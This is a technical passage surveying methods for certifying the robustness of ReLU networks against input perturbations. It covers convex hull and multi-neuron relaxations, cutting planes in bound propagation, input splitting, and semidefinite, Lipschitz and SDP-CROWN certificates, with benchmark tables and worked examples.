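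The triangle's upper line is the average of the two, so it is weaker than the two together. Similarly, $h_2 \le 1+x$ and $h_2 \le 1-y$. Adding $h_1 \le 1+y$ and $h_2 \le 1-y$ gives $h_1+h_2 \le 2$.

The general formula covers a neuron $h = \max(0, w\cdot x+b)$ whose inputs vary independently between limits $L_i$ and $U_i$. Suppose all the weights are positive (a negative weight swaps the two limits of its input). For a set $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the pre-activation when the inputs in $I$ are at their lower limits and all the others are at their upper limits. Choose a set $I$ and a further input $k$ such that $\ell(I) \ge 0$ but $\ell(I\cup\{k\}) < 0$. Then

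$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i\in I} w_i(x_i-L_i) + \frac{\ell(I)}{U_k-L_k}\,(x_k-L_k).$$

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that these inequalities, together with $h\ge 0$, $h \ge w\cdot x+b$ and the input limits, exactly describe the neuron's convex hull. Therefore, no convex relaxation of that neuron over the same input limits can be tighter.

The convex hull's advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Consider $\max(0, x_1+\dots+x_n)$ with every $x_i$ in $[-1,1]$ and $n$ even. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are $-1$, the neuron outputs 0. The triangle allows values up to $n/2$ there, while the convex hull allows only 0, because at a corner of the box it contains only the neuron's true output.

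A neuron with $d$ non-zero weights can have up to $\lceil d/2\rceil\binom{d}{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ such inequalities, which is 2 for two inputs, as in the example, but about $5\times10^{30}$ for a hundred. The program doesn't need to list them. Given a point that satisfies the current constraints, it can find the most violated inequality by sorting the inputs. It computes how far each input has moved from its lower limit towards its upper one, as a fraction of the range, and adds inputs to $I$ in increasing order of this fraction. It stops at the first input that would make $\ell$ negative, which becomes $k$ instead of joining $I$. A more careful version avoids the full sort and takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

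The paper presents two algorithms based on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves the LP again, for three rounds. FastC2V doesn't need an LP solver. It runs a backward pass with the usual lines, finds the worst input, and runs a forward pass to compute the corresponding hidden values. Where it finds a violated inequality for a neuron, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality, and then it repeats the backward pass. This works because bound propagation can substitute any linear function of the previous layer's outputs, not only a line in the pre-activation.

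The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, excluding misclassified ones, with the average seconds per image in brackets. None of these methods uses branching. "6×100" means six layers of 100 neurons, and the last column gives the number of images for which gradient attacks failed.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
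| MNIST 6×100 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (136.7) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (385.6) | 384 (759.4) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218.2) | 601 (402.8) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,824.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102.0) | 831 |
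| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (104.8) | 482 |

FastC2V beat the triangle LP on six of the seven networks in much less time. So a backward pass with one well-chosen upper bound per neuron can get past the barrier that Salman and colleagues used years of computing time to measure. OptC2V roughly doubled the LP's count on three of the networks. Its running time was 1.2 to 2.7 times the LP's according to the paper's text, but 4.1 times on ConvBig according to the figures in the table.

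Even so, OptC2V left about half the possible images unverified on the first two networks. Its inequalities are the tightest possible only if a neuron's inputs vary independently. In deeper layers the inputs don't, because they are outputs of neurons that all depend on the same image.

### Constraints on groups of neurons

A small change to the example shows why constraints on groups of neurons matter. Let the margin be $1.5 + x - h_1 - h_2$. As before, its true minimum is 0.5 and the triangles give a bound of $-0.5$. This time the inequalities over each neuron's whole input don't help, because at $x=y=0$ they allow $h_1=h_2=1$, where the margin is also $-0.5$. The constraint $h_1+h_2 \le 1+x$ excludes this point and raises the bound to 0.5.

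The point satisfies every constraint on $h_1$ alone and on $h_2$ alone, but the network can't produce both values together. Only a constraint that includes both outputs can exclude the point.

kPoly, introduced in 2019, and its successor PRIMA add such constraints for small groups of neurons in the same layer. For each group, the program encloses the reachable combinations of pre-activations, then derives linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of the group. In the example, the pre-activations $s=x+y$ and $t=x-y$ each range over $[-2,2]$, but since $s+t=2x$, they can't both be 2. The joint constraint can be written as $h_1+h_2\le 1+\tfrac12(s+t)$.

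The number of groups limits this approach. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a group of $k$ ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. A practical method therefore has to use small groups, and only some of them.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared OptC2V with published results for kPoly on the seven networks in the table above. OptC2V verified more images on five networks and slightly fewer on two. The largest difference was on MNIST ConvSmall, where OptC2V verified 436 images and kPoly verified 347. The reported times for kPoly ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, but they were measured on different hardware. The two approaches remove different errors, so a verifier could use both.

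PRIMA has been tested on the same seven networks that Wang and colleagues used to test optimised slopes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) list the results in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, alongside those for Beta-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, and their own method, GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to Beta-CROWN. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent over 200 images, with the slope results from the earlier section in the first column.

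| Network | Optimised slopes | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Attack failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
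| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 57.5 |

PRIMA's gains over optimised slopes are large, especially on the MNIST network, where it verified three times as many images. However, PRIMA took 136 seconds per image on average, while Beta-CROWN took 21 seconds and verified 70.5% of the images. On all seven networks, branching with simple relaxations verified more images than multi-neuron constraints without branching, usually in similar or less time.

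Combining branch and bound with extra constraints is hard because the constraints often need an LP solver and slow down every case. MN-BaB, which adds branch and bound to PRIMA's constraints, ran on four of the CIFAR-10 networks. It verified as many images as Beta-CROWN on one network and fewer on the other three. It took about 7 to 12 times as long as Beta-CROWN on three of the four networks and nearly 3 times as long on the fourth.

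### Why joint constraints within a layer are not enough

If it were practical to constrain all the neurons in a layer jointly, the program would give the exact answer for a network with one hidden layer. The margin is a linear function of the hidden outputs, so its minimum over their convex hull equals its minimum over the outputs.

With two hidden layers, this argument fails. Let $x$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and let

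$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,x), & h_2 &= \max(0,-x),\\
k_1 &= \max(0,h_1-h_2), & k_2 &= \max(0,h_2-h_1).
\end{aligned}$$

Let the margin be $m = \tfrac12 + k_1 + k_2 - h_1 - h_2$, where a third, always active neuron passes $h_1+h_2$ through the second layer. Since $h_1-h_2=x$, both $k_1+k_2$ and $h_1+h_2$ equal $|x|$, so the margin is $\tfrac12$ for every input.

The network's first layer outputs $(h_1,h_2)=(1,0)$ at $x=1$ and $(0,1)$ at $x=-1$. Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which the first layer never outputs. At that midpoint, the second layer outputs $k_1=k_2=0$ and the margin is $-\tfrac12$. So a method that encloses the first layer's outputs in a convex set and then analyses the second layer over that whole set can't prove a bound above $-\tfrac12$, no matter how many neurons in each layer it treats together. The ordinary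 triangles already give $-\tfrac12$, so the joint constraints don't improve the bound here.

The missing fact is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never positive together. The cross-layer constraint $k_1+k_2 \ge h_1+h_2$ uses this fact, holds for every input, and restores the exact bound. Splitting the input region at $x=0$ also gives the exact bound, because every neuron is linear on each half.

In principle, enough constraints across layers could describe the convex hull of a whole network. Minimising the margin over that hull would solve the verification problem exactly, so finding the tightest relaxation is no easier than verification itself, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out. In practice, we therefore have to choose a few constraints to add.

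### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that tightens a relaxation without removing any true solution. General-purpose mixed-integer solvers rely heavily on cuts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that these solvers sometimes solved problems that specialised verifiers could not finish, occasionally without branching.

These solvers describe each unstable ReLU with an indicator $\zeta$, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The exact constraints are $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and

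$$h \le u\,\zeta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-\zeta), \qquad \zeta\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $\zeta$ may take any value from 0 to 1, the two upper constraints combine into the triangle's upper line. The indicators are useful because they must be whole numbers in the exact problem. For example, if the other constraints imply $2\zeta_1+2\zeta_2\le 3$, then $\zeta_1+\zeta_2$ is at most 1.5, and since it must be a whole number, it is at most 1. This rounded constraint, called a cut, excludes fractional solutions that the relaxation would allow. A cut can combine indicators, inputs and outputs of neurons from any layer.

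Adding cuts to an LP is easy, but solving the LP takes too long on a large network. GCP-CROWN includes them in the backward pass instead. Write a cut as $c(x)\le d$, where $c$ is a linear expression in any of the network's variables. For any weight $\beta \ge 0$,

$$m \;\ge\; m + \beta\,(c-d),$$

because $c-d$ is never positive. The program bounds the right-hand side with an ordinary backward pass, adjusted to handle the indicators. Every $\beta\ge0$ gives a sound bound, and $\beta=0$ ignores the cut. Gradient ascent can therefore optimise the weights of the cuts together with the slopes.

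In the first example, the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$ and the cut is $h_1+h_2-x\le1$. Adding the cut with weight $\beta$ gives

$$m \ge 2.5 - (1-\beta)(h_1+h_2) - \beta x - \beta.$$

For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, substituting the upper lines into this gives $0.5 - x + \beta$, which is at least $\beta-0.5$. The bound is positive when $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. At $\beta=1$, the hidden outputs cancel and the bound is exact.

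To find the cuts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues run a commercial mixed-integer solver with its branching switched off. The solver runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the main program collects new cuts as they arrive, without waiting for the solver. The cuts hold over the whole ball, so they remain valid in every case of the search. The program starts with the easiest cases, which leaves more time to find cuts for the difficult ones.

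All published GCP-CROWN results include branching, so they don't show what the cuts achieve alone. The closest comparison is with Beta-CROWN, since GCP-CROWN without cuts is the same program. Cuts raised verified accuracy on all seven networks in the table above, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Average times fell on two networks, hardly changed on one and rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 on the other four.

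On oval20, a standard set of CIFAR-10 verification problems, GCP-CROWN solved every problem on all three networks. On the first network, adding cuts reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 with Beta-CROWN to 2,600, and the average time from 118 to 4 seconds. Most of that time difference comes from three of the 100 problems, which Beta-CROWN failed to finish within an hour. Counting each as 3,600 seconds adds 108 seconds to its average, and the other 97 averaged about 10 seconds. Cuts seem to help most on the hardest problems. On the third network, where neither method timed out, the average time fell only from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, and the average number of branches rose from 41 to 111.

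A different baseline gives some idea of what cuts do before branching. The researchers gave a mixed-integer solver the tight intervals from alpha-CROWN and let it use its own cuts and branching. On the harder oval21 set, it verified 15 of 30 problems, while the best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11. They found that it explored far fewer branches than the specialised verifiers and that its initial cuts could often settle a problem with little branching. GCP-CROWN verified 23, with an attack ruling out three of the remaining seven. (The paper's text says 22, but its table says 23.)

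### Learning cuts from finished cases

On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may not find any cuts before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) introduce BICCOS in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, a method that derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead.

Suppose the search has proved that the margin is positive whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. An ordinary verifier closes that case and makes no further use of the result. BICCOS turns it into the cut

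$$\zeta_1+\zeta_3 \ge 1,$$

which requires at least one of the two neurons to be active. The cut can tighten the bound in other parts of the search, including cases that have not split either neuron. In general, if a finished case fixed the neurons in $P$ as active and those in $N$ as inactive, the cut is

$$\sum_{i\in P}\zeta_i - \sum_{i\in N}\zeta_i \;\le\; |P|-1.$$

This cut removes actual inputs, unlike the cuts from a mixed-integer solver. The search has already proved those inputs safe, so only the remaining ones need checking. The new bound may no longer be a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, but if it is positive, the whole ball is still certified.

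Cuts with many neurons are usually weak. A cut on $k$ neurons excludes only one of their $2^k$ combinations, and fractional indicators can easily satisfy it. For example, if all $k$ neurons in the finished case were active, setting every indicator to $1-1/k$ satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It scores how much each split contributed to the proof, drops neurons that seem unnecessary, and keeps the shorter cut if the remaining splits are still enough to prove the case. It also explores many shallow search trees before the main search to collect cuts with few neurons.

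Zhou and colleagues had to extend GCP-CROWN to use these cuts, because a split fixes an indicator that may appear in existing cuts. Rewriting the cuts for each case would take too long, since every case has different splits, so they add an adjustable weight for each split neuron, which lets all cases share the same cuts. They report hundreds of useful cuts per problem and more verified instances on a wide range of benchmarks, including large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks where cuts from mixed-integer solvers could not help. BICCOS cannot improve a single bound computed before branching, because its cuts come from finished branches.

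### Splitting the input region

A program can also divide the input region into parts and bound the margin on each, instead of adding constraints to one large problem. The smallest of these bounds is valid for the whole region. Each part has narrower pre-activation intervals and therefore smaller triangles, so the LP bound never gets worse.

In *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied where to divide the input region. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, they divide it along the surfaces where each neuron's pre-activation is zero. Every neuron is then linear on every part, so solving an LP on each part gives the exact answer. But there can be up to $2^n$ parts, so the method is practical only for very small $n$.

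They therefore looked for the best single cut along one of these surfaces. If a neuron has a negative coefficient $v_i$ in the margin, the bound uses its upper line, and the error is largest at $z=0$, where it equals

$$|v_i|\,\frac{u_i|l_i|}{u_i+|l_i|}.$$

Adding this over all such neurons bounds the total error of the LP. Splitting a neuron removes its term, so the rule is to split the neuron with the largest term. The split is the same as one branch-and-bound step on a first-layer ReLU, and the rule takes almost no time to evaluate.

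Minimising a limit on the error, as the rule does, does not always minimise the error itself. In the example with margin $2.5-h_1-h_2$, each neuron contributes $2\cdot2/4=1$ to the limit. Splitting on $x+y=0$ lowers the limit from 2 to 1, but the actual error stays at 1 because, at the corner $(1,1)$ of the part where $x+y\ge0$, the second neuron's pre-activation is zero and its triangle still allows an output of 1. A cut along $y=0$, which is not among the rule's candidate surfaces, improves the bound from $-0.5$ to about $-0.17$. Splitting on both neurons gives four parts and the exact value of 0.5.

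The original analysis also assumes that the relaxed and true problems have the same worst input. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption. Its limit on the error depends on the distance between the two worst inputs, which is usually unknown in advance. The paper also proves that finding the split that minimises the actual error is NP-hard, which is a good reason to choose the split with a simple rule.

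Anderson and colleagues tested the 2020 method on a network with one layer of three ReLUs, which classified flowers from the Iris data set into three species using four measurements. The best two-part split certified all ten test inputs, while the ordinary LP and the other two possible splits certified none. Splitting raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds, as expected for solving two LPs instead of one. When they added a second layer, the chosen split still gave the tightest LP bound, but the theory no longer limits the error. These networks are far too small to show how the method would perform on images.

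Making the parts smaller in every direction also brings the LP bound closer to the exact answer, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box gives 32 parts for five inputs and $2^{784}$ for an MNIST image. Verifiers therefore tend to split the input for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance controllers in the ACAS Xu benchmark, and split neurons for image classifiers.

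## Tightening certificates for Euclidean perturbations

Most of the results so far concern $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, where the input region is a box. For $\ell_2$ perturbations the region is a ball, and the same methods do much worse. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network called ConvLarge at an $\ell_2$ radius of 8/255. Alpha-CROWN, the backward pass with optimised slopes, verified 2.5% of the images. A much cruder method, which multiplies one number per layer together, verified 47.5%. An attack failed on 72.5%, so most of the images that alpha-CROWN failed to verify may well be safe.

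### What a box adds to a ball

The backward pass treats the input ball correctly, because it minimises the final linear function over the ball using the dual norm. The looseness comes from the bounding lines, because each line has to hold over its neuron's whole interval, and the intervals of a layer together form a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions has corners $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre. This distance is 28 times the ball's radius for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, and about 55 times for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

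Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with

$$f(x) = -\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2)$$

on the unit ball. Each input ranges over $[-1,1]$, and both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so both take the upper line $\tfrac12x_i+\tfrac12$. This gives $f(x) \ge -\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2-1$. The coefficients have a Euclidean norm of 0.707, so the bound over the ball is $-1.707$. The true minimum is $-\sqrt2$, or about $-1.414$, at $x_1=x_2=0.707$.

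There is no lower slope to optimise here, and the intervals are already exact. The offset of $-1$ is needed only at the corners of the box, such as $(1,1)$, which lie outside the ball.

The bound loosens as the number of neurons grows. For $n$ ReLUs on the unit ball, the same calculation gives $-(n+\sqrt n)/2$, while the true minimum is $-\sqrt n$. With 100 neurons, the bound is $-55$ and the minimum is $-10$. The gap arises because the box lets every neuron reach its worst point at once, while a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length has to divide that length among them.

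### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe a ReLU $h=\max(0,z)$ by three constraints:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h(h-z)=0.$$

The last constraint requires $h$ to equal either $0$ or $z$. It contains products of variables, so it can't be used in a linear program. The method therefore introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network and arranges these variables in a symmetric matrix $P$. All three constraints are linear in the entries of $P$.

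If the entries of $P$ were true products, then $P$ would equal $vv^\top$, where $v$ lists the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs. This requirement is not convex, so the relaxation keeps only one of its consequences, that $y^\top P y \ge 0$ for every vector $y$. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. For true products, $y^\top P y$ is the square of $y\cdot v$, so the condition prevents $P$ from giving any linear combination of the entries of $v$ a negative square. Minimising a linear function under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP).

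This condition links neurons that the triangle relaxation treats separately. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of neurons as the previous section, $h_1=\max(0,x+y)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x-y)$ with $x$ and $y$ in $[-1,1]$. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is at most 2, but the triangles allow 3. Write $s=x+y$ and $t=x-y$. The intervals allow $s$ and $t$ to equal 2 together, which would make $s^2+t^2$ equal to 8. The SDP retains the identity $s^2+t^2=2x^2+2y^2$, so this sum can't exceed 4. Since a ReLU equals $(z+|z|)/2$,

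$$h_1+h_2 = x+\tfrac12(|s|+|t|) \le 1+\tfrac12\sqrt{2(s^2+t^2)} \le 1+\sqrt2.$$

The SDP's optimum is this value, about 2.414. The SDP therefore gives a lower bound of 0.086 on the margin $2.5-h_1-h_2$, compared with $-0.5$ from the triangles. Because this bound is positive, it certifies the region without an added cut or a split.

For a layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs and random weights of $+1$ or $-1$, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the LP's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. A Euclidean ball suits the SDP particularly well because $\|x-x_0\|_2^2\le\epsilon^2$ is already a quadratic constraint.

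The experiments in that paper used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST. On an adversarially trained network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the SDP failed to certify 18% of 1,000 test images, and the LP certified none. An attack succeeded on 9% of the images. Both relaxations used interval arithmetic to compute the limits on hidden neurons, so part of the LP's failure comes from loose limits rather than the triangles.

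The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about five. Chiu and colleagues say the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons and becomes impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. At that size $P$ has 100 million entries. ConvLarge has about 65,500 inputs and neurons, some 50 times as many as the networks in the 2018 experiments. If the time grew cubically, 25 minutes would become roughly six years per image.

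### Lipschitz certificates

A much faster approach uses a single number for the whole network. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$, and no smaller number will do. A margin subtracts one score from another, so a perturbation of length $r$ changes it by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,r$. As Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, every input therefore has a certified radius of

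$$r = \frac{\min_j m_j(x_0)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a smallest margin of 2 and $L = 5$, the radius is 0.28. Any upper bound on $L$ is safe to use, and a tighter one increases the radius of every image. The weakness is that $L$ has to cover the steepest part of the function, even if that part is far from any real image.

The simplest upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The product is usually too large, because a layer rarely sends its output in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most.

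LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, looks for a smaller bound by optimisation. Take two inputs and let $\Delta$ denote the difference between corresponding values in the network. An activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1 satisfies $\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)\ge0$ for every neuron. LipSDP searches for weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ and the smallest $L^2$ such that

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|\Delta f\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)$$

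for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. The right-hand side is never negative for the real network, so neither is the left, which is the Lipschitz condition. Finding the weights is again a semidefinite program.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a network on which the difference is easy to see:

$$f(x)=\tanh(1+x)+\tanh(1-x)-0.5.$$

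Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. As $x$ changes, the two terms change the output in opposite directions, and LipSDP with one weight per neuron gives a bound of 1. The function's steepest slope is about 0.93.

Pauli and colleagues chose this network to show that the most accurate version of LipSDP is unsound. That version adds a weight for each pair of neurons, on the assumption that

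$$(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\bigl((\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)-(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\bigr)\ge0.$$

In the example, both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, so $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2=0$ and the left-hand side becomes $-(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)^2$. The assumption then fails whenever the outputs change by different amounts, and the program wrongly certifies an arbitrarily small constant. The versions with one weight per neuron or one per layer remain valid. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the set of weights from the lemma that Pauli and colleagues disproved, so anyone implementing LipSDP should check that the weights are restricted to single neurons.

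With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 82 seconds for a single hidden layer of 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so growth was again close to cubic. They handled deeper networks by splitting them into blocks and multiplying the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the plain product of norms. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restricts the matrix of weights to a narrow band, which makes the large semidefinite condition sparse. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms.

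In tests by Chiu and colleagues, the extra computation verified few additional images. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the product of norms verified 36.5% of the images, LipSDP on two-layer blocks 37%, and LipSDP on the whole network 38.5%. Computing the constant took 0.2 seconds for the product, half an hour for LipSDP on blocks, and an hour for LipSDP on the whole network. However, they had retrained all their networks to have a small product of norms, which left LipSDP little to improve.

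### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN brings the ball into an ordinary backward pass. It keeps the coefficients $g$ that bound propagation has chosen for a layer and replaces only the constant term. Let $z$ be the layer's pre-activations, and suppose they lie in a ball with centre $\hat z$ and radius $\rho$. Chiu and colleagues prove that for any $\lambda>0$,

$$c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\ge\; g\cdot z+h(g,\lambda)$$

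throughout the ball, where

$$h(g,\lambda)=-\tfrac12\left(\lambda\bigl(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|_2^2\bigr)+\tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\right),$$

$$\phi_i=\min\{c_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\;\; g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\;\;0\}.$$

(Here $h$ is the offset, not a neuron's output.) They derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation, but one can also check it directly, as with a cutting plane. Inside the ball, $\|z-\hat z\|_2^2-\rho^2$ is never positive, so adding $\lambda/2$ times it never raises $c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-g\cdot z$. The result is a sum with a separate term for each neuron. Each term is one parabola for $z_i\ge0$ and another for $z_i\le0$, and its minimum is $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$ plus a constant. Summing the minima gives $h(g,\lambda)$.

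In the example on the unit ball, $c=(-1,-1)$, $g=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $\hat z=0$. Both entries of $\phi$ are $-\tfrac12$, so

$$h=-\tfrac12\left(\lambda+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

This is largest at $\lambda=0.707$, where it equals $-0.707$. The offset therefore improves from $-1$ to $-0.707$, and the bound from $-1.707$ to $-1.414$, the true minimum.

For a ball centred at zero, the best offset is exact, and it is up to $\sqrt n$ times smaller in magnitude than the one from the box. No such formula describes the gain for other centres, so the evidence for the method on real networks comes from experiments.

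An SDP has on the order of $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ neurons, while SDP-CROWN adds a single variable, $\lambda$. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a sound bound, so the program can optimise $\lambda$ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Chiu and colleagues used 300 steps of Adam.

The formula also needs a ball around the pre-activations of each deeper layer. SDP-CROWN computes the ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of all the layers up to that point, as in the simplest Lipschitz bound. It therefore has the same weakness as that bound, and if the norms are large, the balls soon become too big to be useful. The paper gives the centre as the product of the weight matrices applied to the input, which omits the ReLUs. A valid centre is the layer's actual pre-activation at $x_0$.

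The benefit also depends on how tight the intervals were. The paper gives the example of a deeper network that equals $-|x_1-x_2|$ on the unit ball around $(1,1)$. Interval arithmetic leads to a bound of $-2$, while SDP-CROWN reaches the exact minimum of $-1.414$. An ordinary backward pass would also have reached this minimum if it had used the dual norm to compute the hidden limits, which would then be $\pm1.414$ instead of $\pm2$.

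### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually tilted relative to the axes. Take the unit ball around the origin and the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

an example from Chiu and colleagues. The image is a tilted ellipse with an area of 3.14. The smallest ball around it has a radius of 1.618 and an area of 8.22. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses an ellipse aligned with the axes, with semi-axes of 0.851 and 1.902 and an area of 5.08. (The paper prints a radius of 1.530 and semi-axes of 0.546 and 1.936, which would leave part of the image outside.) The box of intervals has an area of 4.47. In high dimensions, the mismatch can be far greater, because an aligned shape has to be wide in directions where the tilted one is very thin.

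*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* introduces affine-image SDP-CROWN, a version that keeps the tilted shape. The paper separates two errors. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the reachable pre-activations in a larger set. Functional loss comes from using a poor linear bound over the chosen set. Alpha-CROWN's linear bounds are the best possible over its box, so all its loss within a layer is geometric. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set but still takes its coefficients $g$ from the box, so it can have both kinds of loss.

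Moving the ball in the earlier example to centre $(0.5,-0.5)$, with the radius still 1, shows the functional loss. The true minimum of $f$ is now $-1.5$. The intervals are $[-0.5,1.5]$ and $[-1.5,0.5]$, which fix $g$ at $(-0.75,-0.25)$, and the box gives a bound of $-1.79$. With the same $g$ and the best $\lambda$, SDP-CROWN improves this to $-1.67$. Optimising $g$ as well gives the exact value, at $g=(0,0)$ and $\lambda=1$. The new method therefore optimises $g$ along with everything else.

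To reduce the geometric loss, it gives each neuron its own weight $\lambda_i$. Suppose the previous layer's outputs lie in an ellipsoid with centre $\hat x$ and semi-axes $d$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with $d$ on its diagonal. If a number $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\sigma I \succeq D\,W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W\,D,$$

which means that $\sigma$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the right, then every reachable $z$ obeys

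$$\sum_i\lambda_i(z_i-\hat z_i)^2\le\sigma.$$

This constraint can replace the ball in the proof above. Each choice of weights gives a different aligned ellipsoid around the tilted one, and the optimiser can search for the ellipsoid that raises the margin most.

The difficulty is that the matrix on the right is large and dense, and enforcing the condition exactly would require another SDP. SDP-CROWN in effect uses $\|WD\|_2^2$ times the largest weight, which is easy to compute but often much bigger than necessary. The new method uses a condition called scaled diagonal dominance. Write $M$ for the matrix on the right and choose any positive numbers $l_i$. Then

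$$\sigma=\max_i\left(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}|\right)$$

is always large enough. It needs only sums of absolute values, and gradient ascent can optimise the scales $l_i$ too.

For the matrix above with $D=I$ and weights of 2 and 0.2, SDP-CROWN's condition requires $\sigma=5.24$. The sums give 1.30 with equal scales and 1.153, the largest eigenvalue, with the best scales. SDP-CROWN's condition would also be exact with equal weights on both neurons, but it is loose for the unequal weights that adapt the ellipsoid to the margin.

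With convolutions, the sums take little computation, because two input pixels contribute a non-zero entry to $M$ only if some convolution window contains both. With a 4-by-4 window, each pixel shares a window only with pixels in the 7-by-7 neighbourhood around it, and the GPU code computes just these entries.

### Results on fourteen networks

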